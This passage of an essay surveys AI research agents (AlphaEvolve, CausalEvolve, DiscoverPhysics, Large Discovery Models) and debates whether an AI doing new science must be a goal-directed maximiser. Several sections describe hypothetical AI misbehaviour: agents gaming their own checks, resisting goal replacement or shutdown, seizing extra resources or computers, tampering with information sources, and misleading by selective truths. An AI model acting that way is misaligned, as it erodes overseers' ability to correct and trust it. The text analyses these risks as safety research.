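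| Kind of publication | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% |
| Papers among the most cited 1 per cent | 96% |
| "Flops", cited less than the scientist's least successful earlier paper | 35% |

A scientist who would otherwise have written two papers in the top 1 per cent would thus write almost four. The HHMI investigators also changed the topics of their papers in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of research.

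Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, since scientists who were already about to do better work should not have more failures. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who writes 39 per cent more papers of the same quality will have about 39 per cent more flops without taking more risks. The increase in highly cited papers is harder to explain by volume, because it is more than twice as large as the increase in papers overall.

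The matching can only account for what is on record, such as publications, citations and past grants, whereas the HHMI's reviewers could also judge people's plans and promise. If they were good at spotting scientists about to make a breakthrough, the estimates are too high. HHMI investigators also get more money and a prestigious title, either of which could bring citations, and the effects of these are difficult to separate from those of the longer horizon and the freedom to change direction. Both groups were also already exceptional, so the same terms might do less for other scientists.

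Even if freedom accounted for the whole effect, that would not show that scientists do better without objectives. An HHMI investigator may have a definite goal, but she is free to change it and has years before anyone judges the results. The study therefore supports Manso's explanation more directly than Lehman and Stanley's.

### AlphaEvolve and the score it needs

The most successful recent descendants of evolutionary search do have a set objective. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), the user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve picks earlier candidates from its database and uses language models to rewrite them, rather than changing them at random. The scoring program then tests the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which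 dated from 1969.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, an idea borrowed from Lehman and Stanley's tradition. But the purpose of that variety is to find programs that score higher, and the system cannot start until somebody has written the scoring program. AlphaEvolve and the AI proofs of famous conjectures are strong evidence that a set objective is compatible with discovery when a computer can check the result quickly.

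Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalEvolve*, point out that such systems slow down as they approach the best known results, and may go back and forth between similar solutions. Their system looks for why some programs score better than others. Before the search, a language model proposes other features of a program's output to measure. During the search, a language model also identifies techniques that seem to raise the score. When a technique that usually helps makes a program worse, the system proposes new explanations to test. It found better solutions than ShinkaEvolve, a leading system of the AlphaEvolve type, on four problems.

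CausalEvolve still maximises a supplied score, but Chen and colleagues also prove that a score can leave out what a scientist needs to know. Suppose two theories predict the same score for every program on the available test. In a new setting, program A would beat program B by 10 points if the first theory is true and lose by 10 if the second is. No method that uses only the available test can guarantee a program less than 5 points short of the best in the new setting, however long it runs. The remedy is to use a different test, but maximising the score on the available one gives no reason to look for it.

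### Research as fuzz testing

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, think that most AI research agents rely too heavily on a final score. Their alternative comes from *fuzzing*, a way of testing software by running it on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. Crashes are rare, so a modern fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. If an input reaches code that no earlier input did, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, even though nothing crashed. He and colleagues make three proposals for research agents:

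- Every experiment should give a cheap signal of progress, such as whether it ruled out an explanation.
- The agent should use that signal to choose its next experiment, and not just to rank the experiments it has finished.
- Separate evidence, which the agent cannot use during the search, should decide whether it has discovered anything. They call this *protected validation*.

The third proposal is needed because an agent that maximises a signal may find ways to raise it without making progress. He and colleagues cite a study of agents in machine learning contests, which submitted whichever solution scored best on their own checks. If they had submitted the solution that scored best on the hidden test, the share winning medals would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. Fuzzers have a similar problem, because the fuzzer that reaches the most code does not always find the most bugs.

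#### An agent in a simulated world

He and colleagues tried their approach on DiscoverPhysics, a set of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In each round the agent designs an experiment, sees noisy data on how particles move, and tries to fit a law. At the end it submits one law and an explanation. The benchmark tests the law on hidden cases and grades the explanation.

They first looked at 31 old runs by agents using three leading models, and found two kinds of failure. One agent submitted a law that differed from the agent's own data by 3.7 standard deviations. Another submitted a law that fitted all its data but had the wrong form, because the agent had experimented only under mild conditions where the right and wrong laws agree.

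So they gave an agent two extra readings after every experiment. *Surprise* is how badly the current law fits the data so far, relative to the noise. The *envelope* is the range of conditions that the agent has tried. The agent had to comment on both in one sentence before continuing. (When they put the same readings at the top of the prompt instead, the agent did not mention them for an entire run.) They then compared two runs in a world with three hidden kinds of particle:

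| | Without the readings | With the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Laws the agent fitted | 12 | 12 |
| Misfit to the agent's own data | always more than 20 times the noise level | about twice the noise level at the end |
| Error on the hidden cases | small enough to pass | 90 times smaller |
| Grade for the explanation (0.75 to pass) | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Both runs got stuck at first. In the fourth round, the agent with the readings noted that the misfit was far above the noise and decided to test whether the particles differed in kind instead of collecting more of the same data. It then identified all three kinds and the ratio of their strengths.

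He and colleagues call this "an existence proof, not an evaluation". That is fair, because language models vary from run to run and one pair of runs can't show how much of the difference was luck. The run without the readings still illustrates how an agent can pass a test of prediction with a wrong explanation.

#### What the method leaves out

Fuzzing closely resembles novelty search. He and colleagues say the two differ because novelty search depends on a description of behaviour that somebody designs with the goal in mind, whereas a fuzzer takes its signal directly from what the program did. The difference seems smaller than this. A robot's final position in a maze describes its behaviour without indicating where the goal is, and somebody had to choose which experimental conditions the envelope should record. The clearer difference is that their method keeps a fixed goal, the protected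 test, and uses surprise and novelty only to decide what to do next. A long-sighted maximiser could use them in the same way.

They also say that their method works only within a "declared research problem" and does not cover "changing what counts as the problem, a candidate, or a discovery". In the simulated worlds the problem was always to find the law of motion, so an agent would have got no credit for finding a more interesting question.

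King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces this limitation to AM and EURISKO, programs that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and 1980s to generate new concepts. King thinks researchers have still not resolved how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify. He also defines a self-driving laboratory as one that chooses and performs its own experiments within a domain that people have defined.

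### Large Discovery Models

In *Large Discovery Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) try to extend a search beyond its initial list of candidates without changing the objective. They distinguish *exploitation*, which tests candidates predicted to be good, from *exploration*, which tests candidates that the search can already describe but whose value is uncertain. *Discovery* adds candidates, or kinds of candidate, that the search could not previously reach or model. Testing compound D for the first time is exploration, because D was on the laboratory's list, whereas realising that strain in the crystal matters and starting to vary it is discovery.

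Their system combines a language model, which proposes candidates, with the kind of Bayesian optimisation that Boley used for crystals, in which an acquisition rule gives each candidate a score $a(x)$. The system then favours candidates according to

$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\eta\, a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the language model proposes $x$, and $\eta$ sets how much the score matters. If $\eta$ is 1, a candidate that scores 2 points more than another gets about 7.4 times as much weight, given equal $p(x)$. When progress stalls, the language model can change what the search varies, for instance by adding a new feature of the candidates, and the Gaussian process then has to model that feature too.

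Yu and colleagues tested the system on three problems:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Improving a program that trains a small language model for five minutes | 2.4 times the improvement of a language model working alone |
| Designing part of an antibody, with 200 tests for each of five targets | Binding energy 18.2% lower (better) than a language model alone, and about level with a specialised method |
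| Designing molecules against a cancer-related protein, with 80 rounds of tests | A 62.4% better set of trade-offs between two goals than a language model alone, and 63.1% better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation |

The first figure depends on which run is used for comparison. The measure is how many bits the trained model needs for each byte of new text, so lower is better. Starting from 1.007, the full system reached 0.934, and the language model alone reached 0.977 after about 255 experiments. But Yu and colleagues also describe a run of 875 experiments in which a language model alone reached about 0.956. If that run also started from 1.007, the full system's advantage falls from 2.4 times to about 1.4.

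The most relevant test removed discovery by fixing the list of features at the start of the training-program problem. With the rest of the system unchanged, the search levelled off at a worse result. Acquisition rules that gave weight to uncertainty also did better in the end than one that always chose the candidate with the best predicted result. These results suggest that a search with a set objective benefits from trying candidates that don't look best at the time and from new kinds of candidate.

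"Discovery" has a modest meaning here, though. Several of the changes that improved the training program, such as the Muon optimiser, were already in the machine learning literature, so they were new to the search but not to science, as Yu and colleagues point out. All the tests were also computer simulations or calculations rather than physical experiments.

Their mathematical analysis helps to show what an objective can and cannot do. They divide the shortfall of any test into two parts:

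$$R(x^*) - R(x) = \underbrace{R(x^*) - R(x_A^*)}_{\text{discovery gap}} + \underbrace{R(x_A^*) - R(x)}_{\text{optimisation shortfall}}$$

Here $R$ is the true value of a candidate, $x$ is the candidate the system tests, $x^*$ is the best possible candidate, and $x_A^*$ is the best one the search can currently reach. Suppose the best possible superconductor works up to 160 K, the best of the kinds the laboratory knows how to make works up to 95 K, and the laboratory tests one that works up to 90 K. The total shortfall is 70 K, of which only 5 K comes from choosing badly among the known kinds. A perfect maximiser limited to those kinds would still fall 65 K short.

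The laboratory cannot calculate the 65 K gap because it doesn't know what the best superconductor is. The system of Yu and colleagues looks for new kinds of candidate when progress stalls, following a rule that its designers chose, and doesn't estimate the gap when making that decision. Yu and colleagues restrict their definition of discovery to problems where someone can specify the objective and a way of testing candidates. Within those problems, the system can change the list of candidates as it goes, but the criterion for a better candidate stays the same.

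## Whether an AI that does new science must be a maximiser

AlphaEvolve, Large Discovery Models and the agent in the simulated worlds all worked to a standard people had set. A laboratory might prefer an AI that could run a long project by itself. Some AI safety researchers argue that any AI that could do this would be a maximiser or close to one, which worries them because such an AI could do great harm if its goal were slightly wrong. One argument for this view is about what happens to agents with inconsistent preferences, and applies to any capable AI, while another is about what scientific work requires.

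### The argument from sure losses

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) sets out and rejects the argument about inconsistent preferences, which grew out of work by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

1. An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions would accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and competent agents do not accept such trades.
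3. Advanced AI will therefore meet all four conditions, so by the theorem it will choose as if it maximised expected utility.

A series of trades like this is called a *money pump*. In Bales's example, an agent starts with an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has what it started with, less three pence, and if its preferences stay the same, it will keep repeating the trades and lose three pence each time.

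These preferences are circular, so no utility function over the three foods can represent them. If a laboratory had circular preferences among three projects and had to buy new equipment each time it switched, it could lose money in the same way without anyone trying to cheat it.

### What the money pump leaves open

Bales objects that nobody has found a money pump for Continuity. The nearest case is an agent that will pay a fixed price to avoid any risk, however small, of some terrible result. A laboratory with this policy would pay as much to remove a one in a billion chance of an explosion as to remove a 10 per cent chance. That may be foolish, but the laboratory gets a little safety for its money, so it has not suffered a certain loss.

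Philosophers also disagree about Completeness. The laboratory that had not decided what "pure" meant could not rank ordinary neon against neon-20 with some helium. Suppose it has the ordinary neon and a spare cylinder. It might swap both for the neon-20, then swap the neon-20 for the ordinary neon alone, and so lose the cylinder for nothing. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up. It then keeps the neon-20, though it still has no view about which gas is better. Bales suspects that the money pump for Completeness does work if we only want to model an AI's behaviour. Someone who saw only the trades could describe this laboratory as preferring neon-20.

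Premise 2 assumes that immunity to money pumps is worth the effort, which Bales doubts. An inconsistency in an AI's preferences does little harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right things to trade. Fraudsters more often rely on lies or better information, which also work against consistent agents. Making an AI fully consistent would take effort that could have gone into teaching it something useful. Like the three-member funding panel, company boards that vote by majority can have circular preferences, yet companies survive fierce competition. Humans also violate expected utility theory in ways that many animals do not, so greater intelligence may not bring greater consistency.

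Bales accepts the weaker claim that development will push AI towards consistency, especially in situations it often meets or where someone is likely to exploit it. This gives little reason to expect consistency at the frontier of research, where many choices are new.

Even a perfectly consistent AI could care about almost anything. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the example of the twitching robot showed, so Bales concludes that we can't predict anything from the argument without information about what AI systems are likely to value. One AI might rank outcomes by how many superconductors exist in the world, another by the critical temperature of a single sample, and a third by how closely it had followed the laboratory's safety manual. None of them could be money-pumped, but the first two would do very different research, and the third might do none.

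### The argument from unforeseen obstacles

The other argument starts from the work itself. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, consider AI that could do research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, perhaps thirty times as fast as people. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

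1. People can describe what such a project should achieve, but they can't list the steps, because nobody knows them yet.
2. The project will meet many kinds of obstacle that nobody can foresee.
3. An AI cannot store an answer to every obstacle in advance. It has to work out answers as it goes, so it needs some way to recognise which acts lead to the desired outcome.
4. An AI that can reliably complete such projects will therefore behave as if it chooses its acts to bring about outcomes.

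Step 3 is partly about computation. Suppose a project has 20 stages, each with ten possible obstacles, and the right response at each stage depends on everything that happened before. There are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of obstacles, but an AI that waits to see what happens has only 20 problems to solve. Waiting helps much less if the obstacles are familiar and do not affect one another, because 200 stored answers would then be enough.

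Barnett and Gillen define a goal about outcomes more exactly as one that meets the condition

$$I(\text{early acts};\ \text{success} \mid \text{later states}) \le \varepsilon$$

where $I$ is the information, in bits, that the early acts provide about whether the AI succeeded, given the later states of the world, and $\varepsilon$ is a very small number. If the goal is to have a 150 K superconductor by January, then someone who inspects the laboratory in January can see whether the AI succeeded, and learning how it made the sample adds nothing. A rule such as "never heat a sample above 900 degrees" is different. To know whether the AI obeyed it, we need to know what it did at the time, and the state of the laboratory in January doesn't matter.

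Barnett and Gillen's argument requires only that an AI pursue its goal well enough to finish hard projects, and they allow that it may also obey rules about its actions. They illustrate degrees of robustness with a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked to the ground. In a note, they add that their assumptions are not enough to show that such an AI would be an approximate utility maximiser. Their argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that it would be goal-directed.

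### Which research the argument fits

The argument fits a cure for cancer well, because doctors can say what would count as one. Barnett and Gillen's other examples of large projects include developing quantum mechanics and developing microbiology from the first observations of microbes. The argument fits these two less well, because nobody could have described either outcome beforehand.

They could reply that each physicist had a definite problem to solve, such as explaining why hot objects glow in particular colours. This seems right, but it replaces one long pursuit with a series of shorter ones, in which the answer to one problem often suggested the next. A physicist could pursue each goal persistently without any single goal lasting throughout.

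Step 3 also has exceptions, such as novelty search, which solved mazes without rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit. But it needed about 18,000 tests to solve the easier maze, and a laboratory that can make one batch a month would take about 1,500 years to run that many. When experiments are slow or expensive, a researcher has to predict which ones will help, so the argument is strongest for laboratory science.

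Facts that seem unrelated to the goal can also turn out to matter. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used squid to work out how nerves carry signals, because some squid have nerve fibres large enough to put electrodes inside. Barnett and Gillen use this case to argue that an AI doing new science would have to direct its own learning. A person who chose what the AI should learn would need to understand the problem and the gaps in the AI's knowledge, which would slow the research.

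### Whether understanding can come without agency

In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that developers might build AI that understands the world much better than people do but is much less inclined to act on it. He thought humans pursue goals so persistently largely because evolution shaped them to survive and compete. An AI trained to prove theorems or answer questions would not have that history. Ngo also imagined that an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might analyse data brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing after a month.

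Yudkowsky replied that even mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. Scientists must also form hypotheses about the real world and find experiments whose results would distinguish between them, which is already planning. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to plan experiments could easily plan other things, just as an AI that has only driven red cars could easily drive a blue one.

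But Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that an AI might prove one famous theorem by combining a great many memorised patterns with a lot of search, without having the deeper abilities that worried him. He also conceded that an AI that only analysed data it did not help to collect might be less dangerous than one that did active science.

The 2026 proofs show that AI can now do mathematics beyond what people had managed, but we can't tell from a proof whether the system that found it has aims of its own. Yudkowsky and Ngo were also partly debating different questions, since Yudkowsky's car example concerns what an AI *could* do, while Ngo was mostly asking what it would be disposed to do. An AI that can plan any experiment may still plan only the ones that somebody requests, so the most useful test of the alternatives is whether they could choose experiments as well as interpret them.

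### Preferences about acts

One alternative is an AI whose utility depends only on what it does, not on the results. Suppose a planning program recommends an experiment each day. A second AI gets a utility of 1 for running the experiment if the safety rules permit it, 1 for doing nothing if they do not, and 0 for anything else. This AI maximises a utility function, no money pump works on it, and it has no reason to get round the rules, because it does not value the results of breaking them.

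A system that copies a planner's choices, except for forbidden experiments, could otherwise run a research programme as well as the planner could. But the planner still has to work out which experiments will succeed, so this arrangement controls how outcomes are pursued without removing the pursuit. Developers might also have to train two systems instead of one, and judging whether each step was acceptable is often harder than judging the result.

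Barnett and Gillen add that simple rules about acts are easy to get round. An AI forbidden to say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A better rule would forbid leaving people with false beliefs, but that is a rule about outcomes.

### Preferences about a small part of the world

Another possibility is an AI whose goals concern outcomes in only one domain. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any human, but they consider only legal moves and never try to win by distracting the opponent. Boley's program for finding crystals that resist compression is similar. It both chooses which crystal to test next and interprets the result, so AI of this kind can already do both parts of the scientific work.

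A program that considers only combinations of elements is limited by its list of acts, and could never have proposed looking at squid. Developers could give an AI broad knowledge but narrow preferences, so that it read about squid but valued only a better theory of nerves. The narrow goal would not keep its acts narrow, however. An AI whose only goal was to make one compound might still find uses for more furnace time, more money and other people's computers. A chess program is safe mainly because it considers only chess moves, and only partly because of what it values. That restriction is hard to keep in new science, because the useful acts may be ones nobody has thought of.

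### A goal for one project

An AI could also pursue a goal hard during a project and then drop it. Barnett and Gillen describe a puzzle-solving AI that reads the aim of each puzzle and adopts it as its goal, then does the same for the next puzzle. Such an AI could choose experiments, as long as each one served the current project.

They regard this as dangerous. During a long project, the AI might read text that resembles a puzzle description and change its goal by mistake. They also expect very capable AI to keep its final goals stable, because an agent with a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from replacing that goal.

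The strength of this reason depends on what the goal covers. Suppose an AI may be assigned either an easy project next year, with a 90 per cent chance of success, or a hard one, with a 30 per cent chance. If it values completing whatever it is assigned, and a success is worth 1, the easy project is worth 0.6 more to it than the hard one, so it has a reason to influence the choice. If it values only this year's result, it has no preference between the two. It would also lose nothing if someone replaced its goal on 31 December, though it might still resist being stopped in June. Developers would need to know which of these goals their training had produced, and the AI's behaviour during a single project might not show it.

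### A scientist that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most thorough alternative, which it calls a Scientist AI. It argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some states of the environment over others. Unlike a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, a program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, even if it predicts who will win.

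The Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories to explain the data and weights them by Bayes's theorem, with a prior that halves for each extra bit needed to state a theory. The other uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. It keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan.

This design could clearly interpret experiments. To choose them as well, Bengio and colleagues would train a separate generator, using imaginary experiments:

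1. Propose an experiment.
2. Draw a relevant theory at random, according to the current weights.
3. Predict a result on the assumption that the theory is true.
4. Calculate how much that result would reveal about which theory is true.

After many rounds, a neural network learns to estimate the information gain of any proposed experiment. A generator then learns to suggest an experiment more often the more informative it is likely to be, and people carry out the suggested experiments.

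The generator is not quite a maximiser. If three experiments have expected gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 bits, and the generator suggests them in proportion to those gains, it suggests the best one about 63 per cent of the time and averages 0.79 bits. A maximiser would always choose the best and get 1 bit. The generator still comes close to pursuing a goal, because a laboratory that ran every suggestion would be steering towards informative results. Bengio and colleagues recognise the risk that an AI designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and they would exclude tampering from the experiments it considers. They also warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it.

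*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns from a fixed collection of data and whose training doesn't reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. If a project requires action, people or code that others can inspect would carry it out. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent-like program proposes a software patch, the predictor forecasts its consequences, and another part of the system permits the patch only if the predicted risks are low enough.

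A system like this can, as a whole, pursue outcomes even though its most capable part does not. That would answer Yudkowsky's point that choosing experiments requires planning, since the planning would happen where people could see it. But the 2026 paper leaves the design of a complete agent to later work, so it does not show that such a system could complete a large project.

Keeping people in charge might also slow research down. For an AI to speed research up thirtyfold, the work people still do at their old pace can take up no more than about 3.3 per cent of the original time. If people still chose and ran the experiments, and this took 10 per cent of the original time, research could go at most ten times as fast. But slow furnaces would hold back an AI agent too, so only some of this delay comes from keeping people in charge.

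### Who steers AI research now

Companies' AI research practices give some evidence of how much direction AI systems still need. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

The figure is only indirect evidence about science. A person who corrects a small bug and one who decides what the company should investigate might both count as contributing to a change. The figure also describes how one company worked at one time, and does not show that AI needed that much help.

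Who decides what to study is the more relevant question. People chose the problems behind the 2026 proofs. AUTODISCOVERY proposed its own hypotheses, but people picked its datasets and told it to look for surprises. These cases do not show whether an AI could choose good goals itself, because people rarely let it choose.

### One project or everything

Suppose two AIs are each trying to make a superconductor that works at 150 K. One has this goal until the end of the year and has no preferences about anything else. The other has a single fixed utility function that ranks every possible state of the world and happens to rank states with such a superconductor highly. Both would notice that strain in the crystal matters, learn to control it, and look for another supplier if theirs ran out of copper. An observer might be unable to tell them apart for months.

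The two AIs would behave differently when a result fell outside the project. If a sample failed to superconduct but converted waste heat into electricity unusually well, the AI with the fixed utility would already assign that result a value, provided its concepts covered the result, and might abandon superconductors to pursue it. The other AI would have to ask someone whether the discovery mattered. It would also have no reason to continue at the end of the year, whereas the AI with the fixed utility would keep trying to improve the world by its own ranking.

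Barnett and Gillen's argument gives good reason to expect the persistence that both AIs show during the project, but not to expect that they rank all other outcomes, because an AI can overcome obstacles to developing a superconductor without having a preference about waste heat. The money pump argument doesn't show that they must have such a ranking either, since an AI can have consistent preferences about superconductors and be indifferent to everything else.
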